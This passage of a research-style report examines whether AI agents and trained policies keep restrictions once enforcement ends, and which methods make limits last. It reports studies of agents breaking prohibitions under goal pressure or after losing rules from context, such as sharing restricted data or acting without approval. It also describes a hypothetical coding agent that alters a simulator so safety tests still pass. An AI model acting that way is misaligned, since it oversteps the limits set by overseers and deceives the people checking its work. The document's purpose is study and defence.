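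In CAPO's results with GPT-5.1, the same limit on tool calls appears binding for the airline agent and slack for the telecom agent. Both agents could make up to 80 percent more tool calls than a reference solution. On the airline tasks, CAPO's prompt made 77 percent more calls and solved 45 percent of the tasks, while a competing prompt that broke only the tool limit made 152 percent more calls and solved 65 percent. On the telecom tasks, CAPO's prompt solved 75 percent, more than any other prompt, with only 35 percent more calls. The airline scores move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 test tasks, so the gap between the two airline prompts is about four tasks and could be chance.

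In a separate coding test, the agent solved the same 5 of 30 software issues with each of three prompts, and it used the fewest tool actions with CAPO's. If an operator limited tool actions to that number, the agent could still solve the same five issues with CAPO's prompt.

### Losing a rule and having a reason to break it

An agent can break a rule because it no longer has access to the rule, or because it gains something by breaking a rule it still has. The robot with the repaired joint forgot its speed limit because training had changed its network. An agent can also lose a rule without any change to its network, because most of its rules are stored only as text in its context, the input the model receives at each step. Long tasks overflow the context, so the software around the model replaces the older parts with a summary of progress, which can easily omit what the agent must not do.

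Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this in simulated workplaces. They ran five models on 16 kinds of task, such as sorting email, issuing refunds and restoring a failed service, for a total of 1,800 runs. In six of these domains they varied three factors independently:

- Goal pressure: the instructions did or did not add urgency, such as a closing release window.
- Lost constraints: the agent kept its full history, or got a summary that left out the prohibitions.
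- Opportunity: the software did or did not make a forbidden action available partway through.

The agent could always finish the task by permitted means. The simulator counted a violation only if the forbidden action had a real effect, so merely considering the action did not count.

| Prohibitions in context? | Forbidden action available? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0% |
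| yes | yes | 9.3% |
| no | no | 0% |
| no | yes | 55.0% |

Averaged over the other factors, pressure raised the violation rate by 3.2 percentage points, missing prohibitions raised it by 22.8, and having the prohibited action available raised it by 32.2. Part of the last effect follows from the design, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available. The effect of pressure varied by condition and model. When the prohibitions were missing and the action was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent overall, but it raised the rate by 26.6 points for one model and lowered it by 6.7 for another.

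In ten further domains, with pressure, opportunity and missing prohibitions all present, agents broke the rules in 62 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 30 to 92 percent between models. Ying and colleagues then repeated the same tasks with the prohibitions left in, and not one of 250 runs had a violation. Shortening the history was harmless in itself. In four domains, summaries that kept the prohibitions led to no violations, and summaries that omitted them led to violations in 87 percent of runs. (They chose these four because violations were common there, so 87 percent isn't typical.)

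This looks like forgetting under slack rules, since the agents could finish without the forbidden action and a reminder was enough to stop them. But the rules may not have been completely slack. In one task, an agent restoring a failed service had to wait for the release owner's approval before rolling back to an earlier version. Waiting takes time, which matters to an agent told to hurry. The 9.3 percent of violations that occurred with the prohibitions in plain view may have come from incentives like this.

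*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models eight arbitrary rules of format and style near the start of a long conversation. The models kept following the rules that told them to add something but gradually stopped following the rules that told them to leave something out, even though they gained nothing by breaking them. The forbidden habits were the models' defaults, so they returned as the rules' influence weakened.

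*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for the opposite case, where the agent can read the rules but can't finish its task without breaking them. In one, the agent must shrink a set of records to fit a storage limit, but the records under legal hold exceed the limit by themselves. In another, it must release a new version of some software without the required approval. In the third, it must send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data it may not share. In each task, the agent can stop and report the problem.

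The researchers ran four models with and without extra instructions not to leave the task unfinished, which were repeated up to six times if the agent tried to stop early. With these instructions, the violation rate across all four models rose from 29.2 to 58.3 percent, and the commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1 percent. The three open models already had a rate of 38.9 percent without the extra instructions, but the standard software also tells agents to keep working, so those runs included some pressure to persist.

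They then added a simulated user who spoke up during the task, and kept the instructions to persist. The open models' violation rate was 65.3 percent when the user said "I trust you" and 41.7 percent when the user asked the agent why it was confident in what it had just done. The question contained no reminder of the rule, so it can't have worked by restoring lost text. It may have led the agent to look at the rule again.

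Pressure added 29 points here and about 3 in *The Missing Boundary*. The experiments used different models and kinds of pressure, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a larger effect here is what we would expect if pressure matters most when the rule and the goal conflict. Ying and colleagues stopped the violations by restoring the rule, but Lee and colleagues' agents had the rule available all along, so their behavior needs a different remedy.

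Some failures fit neither description. *BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents arrange care on behalf of patients. In 76 percent of runs, the agent read the instructions on when to get consent, and 29 percent of those runs still had a permission violation, such as scheduling care that the patient hadn't agreed to. The violations don't look like shortcuts either, since among runs that achieved all the required outcomes, those with a violation averaged 80 steps and those without averaged 56. Longer runs give an agent more chances to break a rule, and it may lose track of a rule it read 50 steps earlier. It may also fail to notice that the rule applies.

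Violations also occur outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have, with minimal real-world impact.

### From robots to agents

Much of the theory so far comes from robots and other small systems. To apply it to agents, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Training on reward pushes a robot past a binding limit and gives it no particular push to break a slack one.
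2. Developers train agents on reward in much the same way.
3. A restriction on an agent has a price set by its task, as a robot's speed limit does.
4. What the agent learns in training determines how it treats the restriction in use.
5. So once enforcement ends, agents will tend to break binding restrictions and keep slack ones.

The first premise is the best supported. The mathematics is sound near an optimum, but the direct comparison is missing even for robots, because no one in the main speed-limit experiments removed the limit and trained further.

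Some training rewards agents for finishing tasks, which may make them less likely to observe limits. *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, found that every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of its cases, and that breaking limits on the number of tool calls was a common failure. The paper suggests that training which rewards eventual success by trial and error leads models to overlook such limits, but the test doesn't vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis. An agent may also never have trained on the restricted task, and when an operator adds a new spending limit, no past reward has pushed the agent toward or away from it.

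The third premise uses a single figure for the reward lost to a restriction, which makes sense for one task. If an agent does a thousand tasks, the loss can differ for each, and perhaps for most it is zero. A ban on network access could have no effect on reward in 95 percent of an agent's tasks and still be worth breaking in the rest. The average loss would then look close to zero, and violations would cluster in a few tasks.

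The fourth premise is the weakest, because agents read instructions. Unlike a robot, which can't learn of a new hazard from a sentence, an agent can obey a rule it has never met in training, even a binding one. The commercial model in Lee and colleagues' experiment obeyed such a rule in all 48 runs that lacked the extra instructions to persist. Text can also undo compliance. A few added lines took the same model to 27.1 percent without any change to its network. The incentive in that case was the goal in the prompt, not the reward gradient.

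Agents also generalize from text and from other tasks, which can make them more or less likely to respect a restriction. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests may treat an unfamiliar prohibition with the same caution, while one that learned to work around broken tools may treat a blocked action as another broken tool and try to work around it, even if it has nothing to gain.

Both halves of the conclusion therefore have counterexamples. Agents sometimes keep binding restrictions, as that commercial model did, and they often break slack ones when the rule drops out of context. The odds formula still applies, as it does to any other policy, if a developer trains an agent on a task whose best result needs a forbidden action and the agent sometimes takes that action. For an agent that nobody is training, the classification identifies the tasks on which its goal and its restriction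 conflict, but it doesn't predict which one the agent will follow.

### Greater capability and the price of a restriction

A more capable agent might need the restricted resource less, or it might be able to do more with it.

The search agent is evidence for the first possibility. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at step 100 of training to 24.3 percent at step 300. For those additional questions, a ban on searching stopped being binding. Similarly, the math model that learned to answer in three tokens lost far less under a token limit than it would have before training, when it couldn't meet the limit.

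There is also evidence for the second. In the first stage of Tang and colleagues' training, before any penalty, the agent's scores and its number of searches rose together, to about two searches per question. It was learning to use search, so a limit of one search would have lowered its score more at the end of the stage than at the start. *CCTU* reports that GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning followed limits on particular tools better but exceeded the overall limit on tool calls much more often. It probably planned the use of each tool more carefully but also thought of more things to try. In the earlier HalfCheetah example, a speed limit of 10 began to bind only once the body could run at 12.

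Both effects can occur in turn, because capability raises the score with the restriction and the score without it. The price rises while the unrestricted score is growing faster and falls when the restricted score catches up. Suppose that three agents attempt the same set of tasks:

| Agent | Solved without network | Solved with network | Price of a network ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
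| Middling | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Strong | 85% | 90% | 5 points |

Denying an agent network access loses little reward if the agent is too weak to use the network or strong enough to hardly need it. On any fixed set of tasks, the loss is limited because no agent can solve more than all of them. But the loss falls only if the agent learns to manage without the network, and no amount of skill would let an agent report on this year's drug trials without the papers that are online. People also give stronger agents harder work, and open-ended goals such as earning money have no maximum score. A strong agent with an open-ended goal could use any amount of computing time, so a limit on computing time might always constrain it.

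There are few measurements of how capability restrictions affect AI agents. In Tang and colleagues' results, the best search method beat answering from memory by 22.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 20.7 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. The two gains are nearly equal, and the comparison is rough because the models without search had no special training.

A larger gain from breaking a rule also doesn't mean more violations. In a partial test of 20 tasks under pressure, *Concordat* found that the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 never made an unconfirmed change. With so few tasks, its true rate could be as high as 14 percent, compared with 23 percent for Haiku. If the difference is real, it more likely reflects a stronger tendency to follow rules than a smaller gain from breaking them.

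### Limits on agency and on optimization

Some proposals would limit how hard an agent pursues its goals, instead of restricting one resource at a time. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) defines agency by three properties it treats as separate from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people, and goal persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles.

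One proposal is to measure properties such as persistence inside the model. A probe, which is a simple linear function of the network's internal activity, would be trained to measure each property, and another probe would supply a direction in which to push that activity. An operator could then set persistence to any level between −1 and 1, and a controller would keep adjusting the push until the measurement matched that level. Because the push enforces the setting, the original behavior could return as soon as someone turned the push off.

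If such measurements work, regulators could require tests before an agent is deployed, cap agency at a lower level in sensitive fields, and let insurers charge more for agents with more agency. Above some level, the law could forbid further development or deployment, much as it sets thresholds for nuclear material. The case for such a ceiling is that even a small chance of a runaway agent causing a catastrophe is unacceptable, however much reward the agent would have earned.

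Lee and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support, since raising persistence alone doubled the rate of violations. But developers install persistence because it improves results on long tasks, so a ceiling on it would restrict them and give them a reason to work around it. The persistence in that experiment also came from a few lines of text that the surrounding software sent to the model, so a regulator who tested the model alone would have missed it. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing on real agents. Nobody yet knows whether three numbers can adequately measure agency, or whether a probe trained on one set of scenarios is accurate on another.

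A more formal argument for limits starts from the difficulty of stating what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that maximizes a proxy, which stands in for the designer's true preferences and scores only outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs a power grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

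An agent that acts at random could hardly do this. It would achieve nothing, but it would also do little harm. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set between the value of such uninformed behavior and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. Their first theorem says that a fully capable agent can stay above the threshold only if

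bits of information in the proxy ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D is roughly the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer needs about 1/p safe outcomes because most will turn out to be unreachable, and the agent then needs an alternative.

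The result depends heavily on these two numbers, which the theorem doesn't supply. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

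The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Real systems generalize better than that. In a second theorem, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and p is the chance of reaching a group. For a broad group such as "the grid keeps running", p might be close to 1, and a few bits would satisfy the bound. But the theorem requires people to value all the outcomes in a group equally, and they don't when the group is that broad. Another assumption is that whether an outcome is reachable is unrelated to whether people value it. This is doubtful, since people's preferences formed in a world where some outcomes were common and others impossible.

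If the proxy can't hold enough information, the remaining option is to limit the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this by having it maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P is the agent's distribution over policies, P₀ is a uniform choice among the best uninformed ones, and λ is the optimization pressure. This is the objective from the earlier discussion of language models with λ = 1/β. At λ = 0, the agent does no better than uninformed behavior. A little pressure toward a proxy that is at least partly right improves on that, while enough pressure finds the proxy's errors. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, proves that for any limit on information there is some proxy and some level of pressure that beats uninformed behavior, under mild conditions.

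The theorem doesn't give a way to find that level, and a designer who knew the true value of every outcome well enough to find it might not need the limit. The limit also binds whenever more pressure would earn more proxy reward. Training scores would still be rising when the designer ought to stop, so the designer would have to give up visible gains to avoid a harm that the scores don't measure.

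Restricting an agent's capabilities would give up value if the agent could have used its full ability safely. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative, in which the agent keeps learning about people's preferences as it works instead of maximizing a fixed proxy. It could then ask about the few outcomes it can reach, and the designer wouldn't have to rank all the others beforehand.

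## Ways to make a limit last

A designer who expects enforcement to end can change the reward, train the policy to a stricter limit, keep penalizing violations, or restrict what later training can do to the policy. Alternatively, the designer can keep a separate guardrail running, so that the limit never depends on the policy alone.

### Stop paying for the violation

The most direct way to make a limit last is to remove the incentive to break it. Suppose a runner earns a reward equal to its speed on each step, has a top speed of 6.4 meters per second, and must not exceed 3.2. Running at top speed earns twice the reward of running at the limit, so the limit is binding. If the designer instead caps the reward at 3.2, every speed from 3.2 to 6.4 earns the same reward. Some reward-maximizing policy now satisfies the limit, so the limit is slack, and further training creates no pressure to exceed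 it.

Training doesn't push the runner to slow down either. If its speed drifts up to 4 as a side effect of some other change, it loses no reward. A small penalty for effort, like the one in HalfCheetah's reward, would help because running faster takes more effort and no longer earns extra reward.

The cap also has to be below the limit if the runner's speed fluctuates. Suppose the speed is 0.3 above its average on half the steps and 0.3 below on the other half. With the cap at the limit of 3.2, a runner averaging 3.2 earns 3.2 on fast steps and 2.9 on slow ones, or 3.05 on average. Raising the average to 3.5 brings the slow steps up to 3.2, so the runner earns the full reward but breaks the limit on half of its steps. With a cap of 2.6, an average of 2.9 earns the full reward, and the fast steps just meet the limit. The runner's average speed is then about 9 percent below the limit.

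All this assumes that the designer knows which part of the reward encourages speed. A delivery robot might receive a reward of 10 per delivery, with no term for speed. If each delivery is a 200-meter trip, the robot makes 10 deliveries in 1,000 seconds at 2 meters per second and 20 at 4 meters per second, so the delivery reward encourages speeding. Rewarding at most 10 deliveries removes most of the incentive. But if each second of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1 percent, the first delivery is worth about 9.5 at the higher speed and 9.0 at the lower one. The robot still has an incentive to hurry, which comes from the discounting and not from any term in the reward function.

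The designer of a language model can leave a quantity out of the objective. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. If time on the site earned reward, a rule against stringing users along could become binding.

This remedy makes a limit persist for the first of the three reasons, that violating it earns no extra reward. That holds only as long as the reward function stays the same. If a later developer trains the same runner for speed without a cap, the incentive to exceed the limit returns at once, and the policy may have nothing else that keeps it within bounds.

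### Keep a distance from the limit

Designers often leave the reward unchanged and train to a stricter limit than the one they care about. The runner with three policies could train under a limit of 15 when the real limit is 25. Its best mix then uses the medium policy in 37.5 percent of episodes and earns 14.5 instead of 17.5.

In return, the stricter limit delays the violation. If enforcement ends and training on reward continues with the same step size, each update adds 0.48 to the cost, so the runner breaks the real limit on the 21st update instead of the first. The push toward higher cost is just as strong at 15 as at 25, since the shadow price is 0.3 at both. On other concave frontiers, it can be stronger at the stricter limit, because a concave frontier is at least as steep there. A margin absorbs noise and small drifts, which is often enough, but it doesn't make staying inside the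 limit more rewarding.

The margin can also be part of the penalty. Many penalties start only once the policy exceeds its limit, so training gets no warning as the policy approaches. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces an algorithm called IP3O, whose penalty changes gradually from a bonus into a charge. If x is the policy's cost minus the limit, the penalty is η times

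x when x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

Inside the limit this is negative, so the policy receives a bonus for spare budget. The bonus levels off at ηα. If it kept growing, a robot that has to get past a pond could get more reward by staying far from the water than by reaching its goal.

The two settings, η and α, determine where the policy stops. The penalty for an extra unit of cost is η at the limit and η × exp(x/α) inside it. With η = 1 and α = 0.5, the runner settles where this penalty equals the shadow price of 0.3, which is 0.6 units inside the limit, at a cost of 24.4. With α = 0.1, it settles only 0.12 units inside. In the paper's tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised rewards but led to frequent violations, as expected with such a thin margin. Raising α above 0.5 made little difference to compliance.

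The paper also has a theorem that training with this penalty solves the original constrained problem whenever η is at least the Lagrange multiplier. That is only approximately true. The runner's exact solution uses all 25 units, and stopping at 24.4 loses 0.18 of reward. (A second theorem bounds the error from this and other approximations.)

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, used a wider margin for a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. They limited how fast its joints could move and accelerate, among other things, with much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. As with the lunar robot's soft limits, approaching or breaking a limit reduces all future reward by a factor δ. Below 70 percent of the limit, δ is zero. From there up to the limit it is

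δ = p × (1 − (1 − u)²)

where u rises from 0 at 70 percent to 1 at the limit, and p is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs. An arm joint may turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. At 1.275, which is 85 percent of that, u is 0.5 and δ is already 0.375, so the robot gives up more than a third of its future reward without having broken any rule.

Panchal and colleagues also tried starting the penalty earlier and later:

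| Penalty starts at | Steps breaking the upper-body acceleration limit | Error in walking speed | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | 3.50% | 0.40 m/s | 27.5 |
| 70% | 0.10% | 0.30 m/s | 35.0 |
| 90% | 0.16% | 0.30 m/s | 37.2 |

Moving the start from 90 to 70 percent cut these violations by more than a third and reduced the reward by 6 percent. Moving it to 50 percent made the margin too wide. Training broke down, and the robot violated its limits far more often than with the narrower margins.

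The penalty exists only during training, so the real robot walked without it, and its arm commands changed 2.5 times more slowly than those of a robot trained with smoothness rewards. This is a good result on something like a removal test, but continued training without the penalty could well undo it. The policy with the highest task reward, 39.0, broke the acceleration and command-rate limits on 5 to 8 percent of steps, which suggests that the limits are binding and that the incentive to break them remains.

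### Keep charging for violations

Another option is to keep the penalty permanently and give it a large enough weight. For the runner, the first unit of cost adds 0.3 to the reward, and because the frontier is concave, no later unit adds more. With a penalty weight above 0.3, a violation of any size therefore adds more to the penalty than to the reward. At a weight of 0.4, the slow policy scores highest.

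The runner now uses none of its budget and earns 10, when it could have earned 17.5 under a limit of 25. Under a true ban this loss doesn't arise, because there is no budget to use. But the method only works if some finite penalty weight removes all violations. In problems with continuous choices, the frontier can be vertical at zero violations, and then no finite weight removes the last small ones.

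A weight that is high enough today may be too low for another task or a better runner. The table gives each policy's reward minus 0.4 times its cost.

| Situation | Slow | Medium | Fast | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 10 | 6 | −10 | above 0.3 |
| New task pays twice as much for the same running | 20 | 28 | 20 | above 0.6 |
| Runner learns a sprint that raises the fast reward to 60 | 10 | 6 | 20 | above 0.5 |

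The medium policy wins in the second row and the fast one wins in the third, even though the penalty and the safety rule have not changed. Panchal and colleagues describe the same problem with smoothness rewards for humanoids. Weights that work in one environment often fail in another, and as the terrain gets harder, the reward for following commands outweighs a fixed penalty. A Lagrange multiplier would adjust the weight automatically, but it usually starts to rise only after the policy has exceeded its limit.

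While the penalty stays high enough, the policy gains nothing overall by violating the limit, and it may also learn to treat violations as bad. But the penalty is still a form of enforcement. It stops working if a later developer uses a different reward, or if a new task has hazards that the cost function doesn't count.

### Restrict later updates

If the developer controls later training, they can also limit how far it may change the network. Elastic weight consolidation does this with a penalty, which a strong enough reward can overcome. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use a hard boundary:

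1. The designer supplies a rule that labels every move that could lead straight into an unsafe state. A program lists all the states in which at least one such move exists.
2. The program finds a range for each weight in the network such that any combination of weights within these ranges picks a safe move in every listed state. To check this, it carries the ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates bounds on the outputs.
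3. Training on the new task goes ahead as usual, except that after each update the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

The check in the second step works because if a state has two safe moves with a combined probability above two thirds, at least one of them has a probability above one third. The unsafe moves have a combined probability of less than one third, so the most likely move is safe. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent always takes its most likely move.

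Anisimov and colleagues tried this on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the second task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and must avoid the poisoned ones, and the second task rearranges them. The middle three columns give the agent's results on the old task after it has learned the new one.

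| Environment | Later training | Safe choices in risky states | Safe episodes | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
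| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Reward on the old Frozen Lake task fell along with safety, so the unrestricted agent had mostly forgotten the old task rather than gained an incentive to fall into holes. SafeAdapt would also hold against such an incentive, because clipping the weights works however strong the reward is. The Poisoned Apple results suggest that removal tests can miss unsafe behavior. The unrestricted agent never took a poisoned apple on the old task, but it would have chosen an unsafe move in 7 percent of risky states, which its usual route didn't pass through.

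The restriction barely reduced performance in these tasks, although the agent did slightly worse on the new task in an 8-by-8 version of Frozen Lake. A larger network would probably lose more performance, because the calculated bounds get looser with size. This shrinks the permitted ranges, which are not guaranteed to contain a good policy for the new task. The method also needs a complete list of risky states, which is possible to write for a grid but hardly possible for a language model. The guarantee covers only the old task, so if the new task brings new hazards, the designer has to label them and start again.

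Often the original developer has no control over later training, for example because it has published the model's weights. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prepare a language model beforehand. Their method, FRPO, considers every policy within a certain KL divergence of the current one, finds the lowest average reward among them, and trains the model to raise that minimum. Apart from the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, this comes down to maximizing

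−T × log E[exp(−reward/T)]

where a lower T gives more weight to bad responses. As T grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward.

Suppose that two models both average 0.8 on a safety score. One scores 0.8 on every response, while the other scores 1 on 80 percent of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training rates them equally. FRPO with T = 0.2, the value Sabbaghi and colleagues used for safety, still gives the steady model 0.8 but gives the uneven one only 0.32. The uneven model already writes bad responses one time in five, so later training only has to make them more common. In effect, FRPO changes the starting odds in the earlier odds formula by making the worst responses rare before any further training.

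Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with FRPO and with GRPO, a standard algorithm, and then fine-tuned both versions on general instructions or school mathematics. Afterward, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models did. This wasn't simply because they had learned less from the fine-tuning, since the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2 percent on mathematics after training on it, against 55.5 percent for the GRPO version.

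The clearest figures come from an experiment on skill rather than safety. Two models trained on mathematics, one with GRPO and the other with FRPO at T = 2, both scored 73.0 percent on a standard test. After further training on code, the GRPO model's score fell to 42.3 percent and the FRPO model's to 64.5 percent. Their coding scores were nearly equal.

FRPO slows the loss of safety without preventing it. It assumes that later training stays close to the original model. Most of 48 fine-tuning runs stayed within the assumed distance, and models that went beyond it lost their general helpfulness, which would deter an ordinary developer. But these runs used harmless data. In separate runs that rewarded helpfulness, lower settings of T preserved more safety but gained slightly less helpfulness. None of the later training directly rewarded harmful answers, and someone who wanted such answers could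 keep training past the assumed distance or train in several rounds.

### Enforce from outside

If no training method can guarantee that a limit lasts, a designer might prefer not to rely on the policy to enforce it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* for separate components that every plan and motor command must pass through. One gate screens plans for unsafe actions, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A second gate adjusts motor commands to prevent collisions. They want both because a collision filter can't recognize when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could is too slow to stop a moving arm.

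Enforcing a limit from outside can be clumsy. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze, still holding the pan. If the gates work together, the robot can continue its plan at lower speed, by another route, and with a clearance of 1 meter instead of the usual 0.3.

The opposing view is that safety should be trained into the model. Training on human feedback or written principles changes what the model tends to do, so it acts cautiously even in situations no one wrote a filter for. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behavior, but they object that when the model does fail, in a situation unlike its training, nothing stops its commands from reaching the motors.

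A guardrail creates none of the three reasons for a limit to last. It makes them unnecessary while it runs, and the policy behind it can become worse on its own, as happened to the robots that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter. Fading the guardrail out helps if the policy can still learn. Otherwise, the guardrail has to stay on permanently.

A guardrail also has to fail in different cases from the model. If a model proposes something dangerous in 1 percent of cases and the guardrail independently misses 1 percent of those, one case in 10,000 gets through. If they share blind spots and the guardrail misses half of the model's mistakes, one case in 200 gets through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the guardrail is itself a large model, since such models often share training data.

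In practice, developers combine the two approaches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent with five layers of protection. The first is rules in the prompt, which work only if the model follows them. The other four are outside the model. The software hides some tools from it, asks the user for approval, blocks commands that match a list of dangerous patterns, and runs checks that users have written. Bui calls the layers independent, so that if one fails, the other four are still in place. But the layers catch different things. If a harmful command matches no pattern and the user has approved everything in advance, the rules in the prompt might be the only layer that applies.

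### Absolute rules and weighed considerations

Developers who build safety into a model must also decide which limits it may weigh against other aims. A strong enough competing reason can outweigh any limit that isn't an absolute prohibition.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains both hard constraints, which an article from the University of Oxford describes as actions Claude should refrain from, and considerations Claude should weigh when deciding what to do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now uses rigid rules only for the hard constraints. Elsewhere it prefers broad principles, because it wants its models to exercise judgment in situations that no rule anticipated.

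A good reason for this division is that someone who wants a model to do harm can keep adding reasons until a weighed consideration gives way, but no number of reasons can override an absolute rule. But the model will also refuse in the rare case where breaking the rule would do more good than harm, so absolute rules suit acts that are almost never justified. The model still needs judgment to recognize which acts a rule covers.

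Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to generate training data, to try to create the third reason for persistence, a learned aversion. Anthropic warns in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. Calling a constraint absolute describes how the model should reason about it, but doesn't stop later training from changing the weights that store it.

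OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly has a short list of red-line principles on human safety and human rights, and a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI has since revised the document, in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* and again on October 29. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the October revision clarified the guidance on core values, human oversight and side effects, and dropped most of the detailed style rules.

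Some of OpenAI's red lines apply to the company as well as its models. For example, it commits never to use its own hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT to make the model deliberately less objective. Further training can't erode such a promise, but the company could drop it in a later revision.
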